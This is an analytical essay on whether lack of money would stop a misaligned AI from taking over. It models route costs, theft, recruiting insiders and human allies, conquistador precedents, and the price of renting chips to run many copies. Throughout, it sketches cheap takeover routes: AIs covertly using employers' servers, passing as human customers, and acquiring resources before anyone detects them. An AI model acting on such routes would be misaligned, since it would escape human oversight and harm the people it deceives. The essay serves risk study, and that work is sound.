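# How much money a misaligned AI would need to take over

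## When lack of money would stop an AI

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. People who study the dangers of advanced AI worry above all that a very capable misaligned AI might attempt a takeover, in which one or more AIs gain control that humans cannot reverse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting such attempts, which is that power and resources help with almost any goal.

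All this is still a concern about the future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that would let a system permanently escape human control. It also recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely such an escape is. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the evidence as concerning component capabilities, not a full loss of control.

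Much of what an AI might need for a takeover can be bought, including computing power, labour, equipment and political favours. An AI trying to buy these things faces financial frictions, meaning legal or practical obstacles to earning, holding or spending money. Some are practical, such as a bank requiring a passport, while others are set by law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine American state legislatures that had introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, and North Dakota and Utah followed. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* also lists Tennessee's ban as enacted, while The Regulatory Review lists it as pending. The newer bills cover property in detail. According to a Missouri House of Representatives summary, one bill would bar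 any AI system from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts, and from serving as an officer or director of a company.

These obstacles support a comforting argument:

1. Taking over requires a great deal of capital.
2. AIs cannot readily get capital.
3. So a takeover is hard.

*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) raises and then answers the objection that an AI that escapes from the company that built it would start with between a hundredth and a millionth of that company's resources, and that it is hard to see how it would catch up.

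The second premise is somewhat plausible, but the first is ambiguous. It may mean that some ways of taking over are expensive, which nobody disputes, or that all of them are. The conclusion follows only if all of them are expensive.

### Comparing the cost with the means

Each route, or way of attempting a takeover, has its own requirements, some of which cost money. Let C be the total cost of a route in money, and let K be the most the AI can raise and spend, given the frictions it faces.

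*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a method from computer security for this kind of problem. It draws the ways to defeat a security system as a branching diagram, with the attacker's goal at the root. The costs of steps that are all necessary add up, but if any one of several attacks would work, the goal costs only as much as the cheapest. In the paper's example of a safe, the cheapest way in without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, at an invented price of $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cost of getting into the safe rises only to $60,000, because it is then cheaper to hire thugs to threaten them.

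The same rule applies to takeover. Take only the routes that would work if the AI had the money, and call the lowest cost among them C-min. Then:

- If C-min is no greater than K, lack of money does not stop the AI.
- If C-min is greater than K, every workable route is out of reach, and lack of money does stop it.

Neither the average cost of the routes to takeover nor the cost of the route that comes most easily to mind affects whether lack of money would stop an AI.

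A constraint is binding if relaxing it would let a plan succeed that would otherwise fail. Frictions, such as banks and courts treating an AI differently from other customers, are not always binding, because an AI might be too poor to take over even without them. Let K-free be the amount the AI could raise without frictions. Frictions are a binding constraint only when the minimum cost of a takeover (C-min) is more than the AI can raise with frictions (K) but no more than K-free.

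Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a general version of this point. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent and Π₂ a larger set that contains it, and suppose that the old plans keep the same value and cost. Then the best expected value in Π₂ is at least as great as the best in Π₁. More money enlarges the set of plans, so on these assumptions it cannot make the agent worse off. But if the agent could already afford the best plan in Π₂, the additional money adds nothing, and a law that takes it away does not hurt the agent. Sienicki and Sienicki add that acquiring resources in the real world takes time and may provoke a response, so a model that ignores these drawbacks is generous to the AI.

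K also includes money held by a cooperative human, if the human will spend it as the AI asks. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* asks how AIs of merely human ability might win a conflict with humanity. In its scenario, human allies rent the servers and buy the property, and the authorities have difficulty responding because everything officially belongs to a person. A statute like Missouri's would not obviously prevent this. It would still put the AI at a disadvantage, because the AI would have to trust the ally, who would be the only lawful owner and could take the assets without the AI being able to sue.

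One cheap route that works is enough to show that lack of money would not stop an AI. Showing that it would stop an AI requires a complete list of routes and proof that every workable one is too expensive. Schneier, writing about attacks on safes and e-mail, warned that whoever draws up such a list may always have forgotten one.

### What money cannot buy, and what an AI can have without it

A cheap route is not necessarily an easy one. C measures only money, and a route can also fail for lack of time, secrecy, skill or trust. *A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios* argues that takeover stories pass too quickly over such problems, including whether more thinking speeds up scientific research, how hard it is to develop and build new weapons, and whether an AI could manipulate large groups of people. A billion dollars would help an AI with research, weapons and manipulation, but would not guarantee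 success at any of them. A route that fails for reasons like these drops out of the comparison, however little it costs.

Obstacles that slow an AI's fundraising can matter even if it would eventually overcome them, because they give people more time in which they might notice it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that containment may be ineffective if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The relevant K is therefore the money the AI can raise before it is discovered, which may be far less than it could raise eventually.

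However, an AI may have access to things, meaning that it can use them without owning them or paying for them. Sienicki and Sienicki treat resources, access and delegated authority as separate contributors to what a system can do, and observe that even a system confined to producing text has influence if people act on what it writes. Cold Takes describes AIs that run on a company's servers and appear to work hard for the company while using its machines for their own ends. Such AIs formally own nothing. Donald Hobson, in a comment on Xu and Shulman's post, noted that resources can remain nominally under one party's control while they benefit another, so adding up who owns what may not help much in predicting who would win.

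An AI often wouldn't have to deceive anyone to get what it needs. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long pessimistic about advanced AI, recalls that early safety researchers argued over how tightly developers would confine their systems, and that few imagined developers would simply connect them to the open internet. Those researchers overestimated developers' caution. Each permission that a developer or customer grants for ordinary commercial reasons is one less thing the AI would have to buy.

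Theft is another way to get money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that a capable AI could copy North Korea, which has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. How much the AI could steal and keep would depend on how well the victims guard their money and whether anyone can trace and recover it, not on whether a bank would accept it as a customer.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2025) gives a simple model of when a misaligned AI would trade and when it would steal. The AI needs zinc, which humans own. It can trade for the zinc and earn a payoff E, or steal it and earn a higher payoff S. If it steals and humans punish it, for example with a fine or a cap on its electricity, it suffers a loss P. Since S > E > −P, the AI prefers to steal if it expects to get away with it and to trade if it does not. Humans will punish theft only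 if they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If the threat of punishment is credible, the AI has to pay for what it gets, so it matters how much money it has. If not, the AI can steal, which removes the market price from C, and being unable to pay that price would not stop it.

Thompson is also optimistic. He argues that even an AI too strong to punish may not take everything if humans can flee to a rival AI, if the AI has a long-term stake in what humans produce, or if humans can refuse to produce more than they need to live. Unlike the optimism described above, his rests on the AI's incentives, so it would hold even if the AI were rich.

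### Four aims with different budgets

The question "How much would a takeover cost?" conflates at least four aims an AI might have: staying in operation when its developers want to shut it down, causing great damage, seizing control, and keeping control.

To stay in operation, an AI needs hardware that humans cannot or do not switch off. Cold Takes supposes that a relatively modest amount of property could house a very large number of AIs. If so, staying in operation could cost little compared with an AI's other aims, but achieving only this would leave humans in charge of nearly everything.

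The cost of causing damage may bear no relation to the cost of gaining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, so a small budget might be enough for a wider range of disasters. Not all of these would be takeovers. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that severe disruption and a permanent outcome need separate arguments, since people may survive, rebuild and regain their institutions. An attack that costs $1 million and does $10 billion of harm is alarming, but we still wouldn't know how much it would cost to gain control.

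The aim most people have in mind is seizing control, and whether a lack of money would stop an AI from doing so depends on how it tries. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes two ways superhuman AI might prevail. It could cause rapid destruction through superior technology or strategy, or it could gradually gain power and resources. A lack of money would most obviously hinder the gradual route, but even there it may not matter much, because people might hand over control without being asked or paid. The Singapore Consensus counts humans passively ceding control as a form of losing it.

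Keeping control involves costs that seizing it may not. Computers wear out, power stations need fuel and maintenance, and today humans do the work. An AI that wanted to do without human cooperation would need machines to do that work instead. These needs may be hard to express as a sum of money, because an AI that had already taken over could commandeer factories it would previously have had to buy. A dollar figure makes more sense if the AI must build its industry before the takeover, while other people still own everything.

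### An invented example

Suppose that an AI has three routes to seizing control, with the following made-up costs.

| Route | Money cost (C) | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Build a robot force | $5 billion | Years of construction without discovery |
| Finance a political movement | $400 million | Voters and officials who respond to the spending |
| Persuade insiders to hand over systems their employer already runs | $50,000 | Insiders who agree and keep quiet |

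With no frictions the AI could raise $600 million. Strict laws and vigilant banks hold it to $100,000.

If we assume for now that all three routes would work if paid for, the AI can afford the cheapest, which costs half of what it has. The average cost, about $1.8 billion or 18,000 times what the AI has, would therefore give a false sense of safety. The frictions have cut the AI's means by a factor of 6,000 without changing the outcome. Lack of money alone would stop the AI only if the limit fell below $50,000, and one sympathetic helper might supply that much.

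Now suppose the employer requires several people to approve any transfer of control, and one of them always reports the approach, so the third route fails for reasons unrelated to money. The cheapest workable route is then the political one, at $400 million, which the AI can't afford with $100,000. It would have had $600 million without the frictions, so the limit on K, which was irrelevant in the previous case, now decides the outcome.

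The two safeguards stop the AI only when both are in place. It can get around the frictions by going through the insiders if there is no approval rule, and it can get around the approval rule by spending $400 million on politics if there are no frictions. Either safeguard would therefore have seemed useless if tested by itself.

Suppose the political route also fails, because money turns out not to buy that kind of influence. Only the robot force is left, which the AI cannot afford with $100,000 and could not have afforded with $600 million. Lack of money still stops the AI, but the frictions again make no difference, because even with a bank account in every country it would be $4.4 billion short.

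The example leaves out that real routes to takeover succeed only with some probability. Suppose the approach to insiders has a 5 percent chance of success and the political campaign has a 25 percent chance. Frictions that rule out the campaign then cut the AI's chance on its best single attempt from 25 percent to 5 percent. A takeover is still possible, but the reduction is large and well worth having. It is smaller if the AI can repeat the cheaper attempt. At $50,000 each, the AI can afford two tries, which give it a nearly 10 percent chance in total if they are independent. If the first failure exposes the AI, however, it will not get a second try.

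## Whether an AI must be as rich as its opponents

The invented example compared the AI's money with the price of each route, but people also often compare it with its opponents' money. By that measure, an AI far poorer than the company that built it will lose to that company, and has even less chance against the rest of the world.

Xu and Shulman set out the argument with an imaginary company, Alpha, which spends a trillion dollars creating Alice, an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). Alice copies itself onto the internet and competes with Alpha. The escaped copy's one advantage is that it avoids the "alignment tax", the extra cost to Alpha of making its own copy of Alice do what Alpha wants. But given Alpha's 100- to 1,000,000-fold head start, the tax would have to be very large for the escaped copy to end up with much of the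 world's wealth.

### How long it takes to catch up

As an analogy, Xu and Shulman imagine that an employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund goes rogue with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's money. They say that even if unethical business practices gave the employee twice the fund's yearly growth, the employee would need 13 years to catch up.

Let G be the initial ratio of the richer side's wealth to the poorer side's, and suppose that each year the poorer side multiplies its wealth by a and the richer side by d. The two sides are then equally rich after ln G / ln(a/d) years. If G is 10,000 and a/d is 2, this takes 13.3 years.

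However, halving the gap every year takes much more than doubling the fund's rate of return. Hoagy, a commenter on the post, pointed out that if the fund earns 5 percent a year and the employee earns 10 percent, the employee would take about 189 years to catch up. (Putting 1.10/1.05 into the formula gives 198.) To halve the gap each year against a fund growing at 5 percent, the employee would have to earn 110 percent a year.

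| Starting gap | Years to parity if the gap halves every year | Years to parity at 10 percent against 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 7 | 99 |
| 10,000-fold | 13 | 198 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 20 | 297 |

These longer times apply only to money that grows through investment returns. Hoagy added that owners can also move their money elsewhere, and that this can easily happen faster than yearly doubling. He cited the asset manager BlackRock and noted that the large passive funds gathered trillions of dollars with only small price advantages. An AI that could attract other people's capital might therefore increase the money it manages quickly, although clients could withdraw it and would probably want some say in what the AI bought.

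### What the AI's own weights are worth

Xu and Shulman reply that the employee is richer than a bank balance suggests. Much of a hedge fund's value lies in its trading strategies, and an employee who knows them may leave with closer to 10 percent of the fund's value than 0.01 percent. Alice consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. The weights account for much of Alpha's value, and Alice takes a copy of them when it leaves.

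To put a price on the weights, Xu and Shulman imagine Alice selling them to a rival company, Beta. They assume that:

- a monopoly on Alice-powered models is worth one to three times the trillion dollars that training cost
- Beta's arrival cuts the available profits by half
- Beta expects to win between 10 and 50 percent of the market.

At the low end, half of $1 trillion is $500 billion, and a tenth of that is $50 billion, which matches Xu and Shulman's figure. At the high end, half of $3 trillion is $1.5 trillion, and half of that is $750 billion. Their figure is $1.5 trillion, twice what their assumptions imply.

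The low figure may also be too high. Ben Pace, another commenter, objected that two competitors can undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of production, so a second seller may destroy far more than half the profits. Xu replied that he was unsure how this would play out, but that in theory perfect competition drives the price down to the cost of supplying one more customer, which is very low for software.

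With $50 billion, Alice would be 20 times poorer than a trillion-dollar Alpha rather than 10,000 times poorer, and with $750 billion it would be nearly as rich. But these figures are estimates of what the weights are worth to Beta, and Alice may be able to collect much less. Beta would be buying stolen property from a seller that cannot sue, so it would have little reason to pay once it had the file. However, Beta would then be running copies of Alice on its own machines, which Alice might value more than the payment.

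Xu and Shulman also argue that the market for such models would be a sizeable share of the world economy. They quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who reasons that if someone can raise a sum X to train an AI able to take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half of X six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it. Investors who see this coming will bid up the price of chips and researchers until training a powerful model returns perhaps three times its cost, rather than thirty. The weights of a leading model would then be worth an immense amount. But by the same reasoning, other people would already own models nearly as good, so Alice would be rich in a world with many strong competitors. If investors do not see this coming, we cannot use Christiano's argument to estimate what the weights would be worth.

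### Whether resources can be added up

Donald Hobson rejected the wealth comparison because he thought it assumes that an agent has a definite amount of resources, can increase them only slowly by reinvesting, and can withstand sabotage by anyone much poorer. He called this "blatantly untrue", since people can sabotage companies and steal from them. He also suggested that a decisive technology might need only insight and ordinary laboratory equipment. That example is speculative, but his objection doesn't depend on it.

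Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, agreed, and listed advantages on both sides that a total in dollars would leave out. The copy of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to work or quietly undermine Alpha's plans, and perhaps no amount of money would fix that. Alpha has to respect legal and ethical limits that the escaped copy can ignore, but Alpha can ask a government to use force. The two sides also need different things to win. Alice might do better by raising Alpha's alignment tax than by earning money, or might cause a catastrophe that leaves everyone poor.

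Wealth still matters, because sabotage and theft have to succeed, and a richer opponent can usually pay for more guards and backups and survive more mistakes. Hobson and Kokotajlo show that having 10,000 times the wealth does not make an opponent 10,000 times as likely to win. Evidence from actual conflicts is needed to estimate how much of an advantage it does give.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

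In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) describes three expeditions of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and within about two years he and his allies had taken the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. From these cases, Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with a modest lead in technology and cunning can occasionally conquer a large part of the world.

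Counts of Cortés's men vary, but not enough to matter. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, says he had about 400 soldiers against an empire of 6 million people. Mexica Podcast's *Cortes Expedition Personnel* cites Bernal Díaz, a member of the expedition, who counted 508 men and about 100 sailors.

Kokotajlo counts soldiers rather than money, so we need to know what the expeditions cost before his cases can tell us about wealth. Martínez Saldaña (2021), in *Más una cuestión de análisis que de opinión*, reconstructs Cortés's finances from chronicles and legal papers. In 1520 Cortés claimed to have spent about 20,000 pesos, three quarters of it borrowed. In 1529 he put the figure at 12,000 castellanos, half of it borrowed. The two coins had the same weight of gold, so the claims come to roughly 92 and 55 kilograms of gold. Cortés had a motive to exaggerate in 1520, because he wanted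 to prove to the king that he, not Governor Diego Velázquez of Cuba, had paid for the expedition. Cuba's royal accountant, a senior official, earned about 160 pesos a year, so the amounts Cortés claimed equal roughly 75 to 125 years of that salary.

That was very little compared with the wealth of an empire, but more than Cortés had. He borrowed 4,000 pesos in cash and 4,000 in goods from merchants, pledging his estate and the Indigenous people whose labour the Crown had assigned to him. According to Díaz, he also made a secret partnership with the governor's secretary and the royal accountant, who were to share his profits. Velázquez supplied three ships. Ordinary members of such expeditions invested too, and some men went into debt to join the previous voyage, in 1518 (Pinzón Ríos 2020). After landing, Cortés's men founded a town. Its council agreed that the whole company would pay for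 the ships and supplies, and granted Cortés a fifth of whatever they gained after the king had taken his share, so the expedition was partly financed by the wealth it hoped to seize.

By about 1522, Pizarro and his partners, Diego de Almagro and the priest Hernando de Luque, were among the richest men in Panama, according to Varón Gabai (1992) in *El clero y la fiscalización imperial en la conquista del Perú*. They drew in many other investors, but their own contribution was probably the largest. In the legend, as told in Quintana's biography (Biblioteca Antológica, 2019), Luque put up 20,000 gold pesos while Pizarro and Almagro had only their effort to offer. That story rests on a contract dated 1526, which Varón Gabai judges to be false, partly because Luque's heirs did not mention it when they sued Pizarro and Almagro in the 1530s.

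The conquistadors were much poorer than the empires they attacked, but they could pay for what they needed. In the terms of the previous section, K was at least as large as C. They relied on credit, contracts and partnerships, which an AI could use only through a human ally. They also had support from a state. Kokotajlo writes that the conquests went ahead more or less without support from home, although he grants that claiming to represent a large state may have won Cortés and Pizarro their audiences. But *The Pizarro Family Enterprise in Sixteenth-Century Peru* describes a private company with political support from the Spanish Crown, and Varón Gabai mentions a hundred musketeers and crossbowmen bound for Peru to help Pizarro against an Indigenous uprising. Afonso had even more support, since he was carrying out a plan he had made with the king of Portugal.

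Allies can make up for an even larger gap in resources. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up only about 1 percent of his army, but the two sides were of similar size, and Cortés had not had to hire most of his warriors. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies who can fight in the next battle. In the discussion of that talk, a participant cited the book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* and added that the local peoples were hostile to one another and were looking for allies against the strongest power. If so, Cortés skillfully used divisions that existed before he arrived.

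How much disease contributed is still disputed. Smallpox killed many people on all sides during the war in Mexico, and Pizarro arrived during both a plague and a civil war. After readers objected that he had underrated disease, Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without plague or civil war. But Afonso was taking ports, so his success is weak evidence about whether an intact empire would have fallen to a few hundred men. Deaths alone would not explain Cortés's victory, because even if disease had killed nine tenths of 6 million people, more than a thousand would have remained for each of his soldiers. A more serious possibility is that epidemics removed leaders and broke up armies when the empires most needed them.

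Many people could afford an expedition to the Americas, but few got anything like an empire from it. Kokotajlo estimated that between half a dozen and a dozen other parties wandered around, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. Pizarro succeeded only on his third voyage. Kokotajlo does not count the other parties as failed conquests, because the Americas had no other empires of that size to attack.

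This suggests to me that an attacker's starting wealth is a poor guide to the outcome when the attacker can win over other people's forces along the way.

### When the opponents' wealth matters

The wealth of an AI's opponents affects a route to takeover to the extent that it raises the cost, C. It does so directly in an auction, where an AI that wants most of the world's advanced chips has to outbid everyone else who wants them. An AI that tries to drive its developer out of business, or to build more weapons than a government, faces the same difficulty, because its opponent can spend several dollars for each one the AI spends. The same applies to industrial competition if the AI needs factories to match those of its enemies. On these routes the AI does have to be about as rich as the people it is trying to beat, and the long waits in the table are a real obstacle.

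By contrast, the cost of stealing a password or persuading an insider doesn't necessarily rise with the victim's total wealth. A company worth a trillion dollars may trust its most important systems to as few people as a company worth a billion. Wealth helps the victim only if it is spent on the right defence. The owner of Schneier's safe paid one employee more, but this left the thief a cheaper way in. For theft, sabotage and the misuse of access, the AI needs enough money for the attempt, which it may have even if it is 10,000 times poorer than the victim.

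Building a coalition can take as little money at first as a theft does, but winning with it can require matching the opponent's strength. Cortés could begin with borrowed ships, but by the final assault he needed an army about as large as the one he faced. An AI that relied on human allies would probably also need to match its opponents by the end, though its allies could supply much of what it needed. Whether money limited the AI would then depend on why they joined. People with a grievance against the existing order may bring their own weapons and positions of authority, while people who join for pay will leave for a better offer, which a government or a rival AI could make.

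## What it costs to rent computing power for many copies

Each of these routes takes work, such as finding a weakness in a bank's computers or writing to thousands of possible allies. An AI could do much of this work by running more copies of itself on computing power rented by the hour. The price of running copies is therefore part of the money cost, C, on nearly every route.

### What a copy is

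To run a language model, a computer loads the model's weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The model then writes one token at a time, each about three quarters of an English word. The chips have to read through the weights for each token, but during one reading they can write the next token for many separate pieces of work, each with its own record of what it has read and written so far. Each piece of work counts as a copy, so one loaded set of weights can serve dozens or hundreds of copies at once.

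Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, imagines a model with 10 trillion weights. The weights take up 5 terabytes of memory, and he assumes each copy needs about 25 gigabytes more for its own record. He also assumes that the H100, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a yardstick, has 90 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 56 H100s. Someone who rented 64 could load the weights once and have room for about 30 copies. After the high cost of running the first copy, the next 29 would add almost nothing, but any more would require extra chips.

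The number of copies is a poor measure of how much work they do, because copies can run at different speeds. Dean calculates that the same stock of future chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The 440,000 slower copies would produce almost 15 times as many tokens in total. A better unit for comparing costs is the human-equivalent, the amount of running time that does the work of one person on tasks the AI can do.

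### Paying by the token

Developers sell the use of their models by the token. For a customer who buys this way:

cost of an hour of human work = tokens needed to do it × price per token

Epoch AI, which studies trends in computing and AI, estimated both quantities in 2025. It took the number of tokens from tests by METR, an organisation that compares AIs with people on tasks of known length. On a software task that takes a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the task would cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer might be paid $50 to $100 for it.

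A thousand human-equivalents working around the clock do 8.76 million hours of work in a year, which would cost between $9 million and $88 million. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so this is the work of more than 4,000 employees. A million human-equivalents would cost $9 billion to $88 billion. The $100,000 the AI had in the invented example would pay for 10,000 to 100,000 hours, or between 5 and 50 years of one person's full-time work.

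Prices have fallen since then. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the firm's staff used billions of tokens in one week of spring 2026, at an average of about $5 per million. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the developer Anthropic's token prices then fell by 49 percent between late August and late November. The same cut would bring SemiAnalysis's average to about $2.50, but that is a guess, since the two figures may cover different models and kinds of token.

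The number of tokens may also have changed, and that probably matters more. Epoch AI's $10 is a price for the tokens a model writes, but SemiAnalysis's average seems to include the tokens it reads, which are usually cheaper. An AI on a long task may reread its notes and files at every step, and so pay for many more tokens than it writes. The table therefore includes a row with ten times Epoch AI's upper figure.

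| Tokens per hour of human work | At $2.50 per million | At $5 per million | At $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2 million | $4 million | $9 million |
| 1 million | $22 million | $44 million | $88 million |
| 10 million | $219 million | $438 million | $876 million |

*Yearly cost of 1,000 human-equivalents working around the clock.*

The bottom row also supports a common objection to the idea that AI labour is cheap, namely that reasoning models are costly per task. These models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and users can have them try several times to get a more reliable result. If the AI needs 10 million tokens to do an hour of human work, at $10 per million, that work costs $100, and the AI is no cheaper than the engineer.

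GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so Epoch AI's range already includes the ordinary cost of reasoning on software tasks that take about an hour. We don't know how many tokens an AI would need for a task such as planning a covert operation over several months, where it may not be able to check its answers by running a program. I guess that in late 2026 a thousand human-equivalents would cost between $4 million and $44 million a year on tasks like METR's, and perhaps ten times as much on harder work.

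### Paying for the chips

An AI that buys tokens is using a copy that a developer runs, under the developer's rules and where the developer can watch it. To run its own weights in private, it would need chips. (The chips that developers already own are a separate matter, because an AI might use those without paying.) For rented chips:

cost of running one copy for an hour = chips needed × hourly rent per chip ÷ copies served at once

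Dean forecasts that in early 2027 a leading company will run 300,000 copies of his 10-trillion-weight model at 230 tokens a second each. The speed at which chips read their memory usually limits this kind of work, and by that measure the company would use the equivalent of 800,000 H100s, or about 2.7 per copy. If each H100 rents for $3.92 an hour, a copy would cost about $10.50 an hour.

Each copy would write 828,000 tokens in that hour, which by Epoch AI's count is between 0.8 and 8 hours of human work. An hour of human work would then cost between $1.30 and $13, close to the $1 to $10 that Epoch AI got from token prices. This match is limited evidence, because both calculations use the same token counts and Dean's model does not exist, but it suggests that token prices are not vastly different from hardware costs.

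These figures assume that the renter has many chips and keeps them constantly busy. The renter with 64 H100s would pay about $250 an hour, or $2.2 million a year. By Dean's figures for memory and reading speed, the 30 copies could write at most about 40 tokens a second each, so an hour of human work would cost between $6 and $58. That is four or five times the price at large scale, though a smaller model would need fewer chips and narrow the difference.

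At the more efficient rate, a thousand human-equivalents need somewhere between 320 and 3,200 H100s. A million need between 320,000 and 3.2 million.

### What chips rent for

There is no single market price for an hour on an H100. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks providers' publicly posted prices. In early November 2026, the median was $3.92 for on-demand chips and $3.26 for chips reserved in advance. Buyers may pay less than the posted price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median price in a sample of advertisements in mid-October was 29 percent higher than an index of actual transactions.

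The largest cloud companies charge more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of H100s. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) gives Google's list price and reports offers elsewhere as low as $1.38.

| Measure of H100 rent, 2026 | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Cheapest marketplace offer, July (IntuitionLabs) | 1.38 |
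| Transaction index, mid-October (EconoTimes) | 2.74 |
| Median posted price, reserved, November (Sarı) | 3.26 |
| Median posted price, on demand, November (Sarı) | 3.92 |
| Amazon, prepaid blocks, October (IntuitionLabs) | 5.97 |
| Google, list price, July (IntuitionLabs) | 11.06 |

Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work. Sarı's November medians are $7.99 for Nvidia's B200 and $9.32 for its B300.

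Rents usually fall as chips age, but in 2026 they rose. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Rents for newer chips rose faster. The investor Tunguz cites an index that shows the B200's rent going from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, rents rose between January and October by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200, which is an H100 with more memory.

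An AI with a fixed budget could have rented less than half as many B200s in October as in January. That is a serious loss, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about how many tokens an hour of work takes.

### When chips are hard to find at any price

During the shortage of early 2026, a buyer with enough money could still find nothing to rent. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks on-demand H100s as sold out in February, March and April. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none at all. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

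Prices did not rise enough to clear the market, partly because of how providers set them. Providers of on-demand chips usually keep their prices fixed for long periods, so when demand rises, the chips run out before the price goes up. There were exceptions, such as customers bidding $14 an hour for B200s that Amazon could take back. But most rentals by value are privately negotiated contracts, and in a shortage the provider can choose its customers. SemiAnalysis describes providers asking for longer contracts and more money in advance, and choosing start and end dates that suit them.

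A buyer with money but no credit record, no reputation and nobody to vouch for it would have trouble renting the biggest blocks of chips. These go to AI developers on contracts of four or five years. Providers like these contracts because they can borrow against them, but a lender will want to know that the tenant can keep paying. Large cloud companies with excellent credit sometimes sign the lease themselves and resell the capacity to a developer. An AI working through a newly formed company could not assure a lender that it would keep paying.

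Paying in advance would make up for some of this. SemiAnalysis's contract prices typically assume the customer pays a quarter of the total up front. For 320 H100s at the reserved price of $3.26 per GPU-hour, a year's rent is about $9 million and the first payment about $2.3 million. A buyer that offered the whole sum up front would worry a provider less, but it would have to raise the money before the copies had done any work, and a stranger who pays $9 million at once may attract questions.

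An AI would need less credibility as a customer to rent computing power in small amounts. Cold Takes notes that people generally don't have to appear in person to rent a server from Amazon, so an AI might pass as a human customer. Training a large model usually takes thousands of closely connected chips, but copies of a finished model can run in separate places, so a shortage of large clusters is less of an obstacle to running them. SemiAnalysis heard of renters who divided up their clusters and sublet them. However, each additional supplier might notice something suspicious. Even 64 chips proved hard to find, and they would have held only one set of Dean's weights.

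The shortage had begun to ease by late November. Parekh reports that SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, cut its price for small clusters of B200s and B300s from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about the lower price, so small customers had been paying roughly a quarter to a half more. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) cites analysts at New Street Research who also saw the cut as bringing small customers' prices closer to those of large customers, rather than as a collapse in prices.

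Chips were still not easy to get. In early November, Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 30 percent of H100 listings, 15 percent of B200 listings and 10 percent of B300 listings. The true shares may be higher, because many listings do not show their stock.

SpaceX was also looking for tenants for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic might give up, at around $5 per chip per hour. Renting them all would cost $2.2 billion a year. By Dean's figures, they could run 20,000 to 200,000 human-equivalents. Anyone renting that many chips would be negotiating with their owner, and the deal would be one of the most conspicuous in the industry.

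### How many copies could run

The best-known large estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes. In 2022 he argued that whoever creates the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same number of operations used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

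Karnofsky's assumption about how much computing power each copy needs is reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens, a copy working at human speed needs between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Karnofsky's figure is near the top of that range, so the objection about reasoning models weakens his estimate less than one might expect. However, chips run models at only a fraction of their rated speed, which Epoch AI assumes is 5 to 30 percent, so the copies would need more hardware than the number of operations alone would require.

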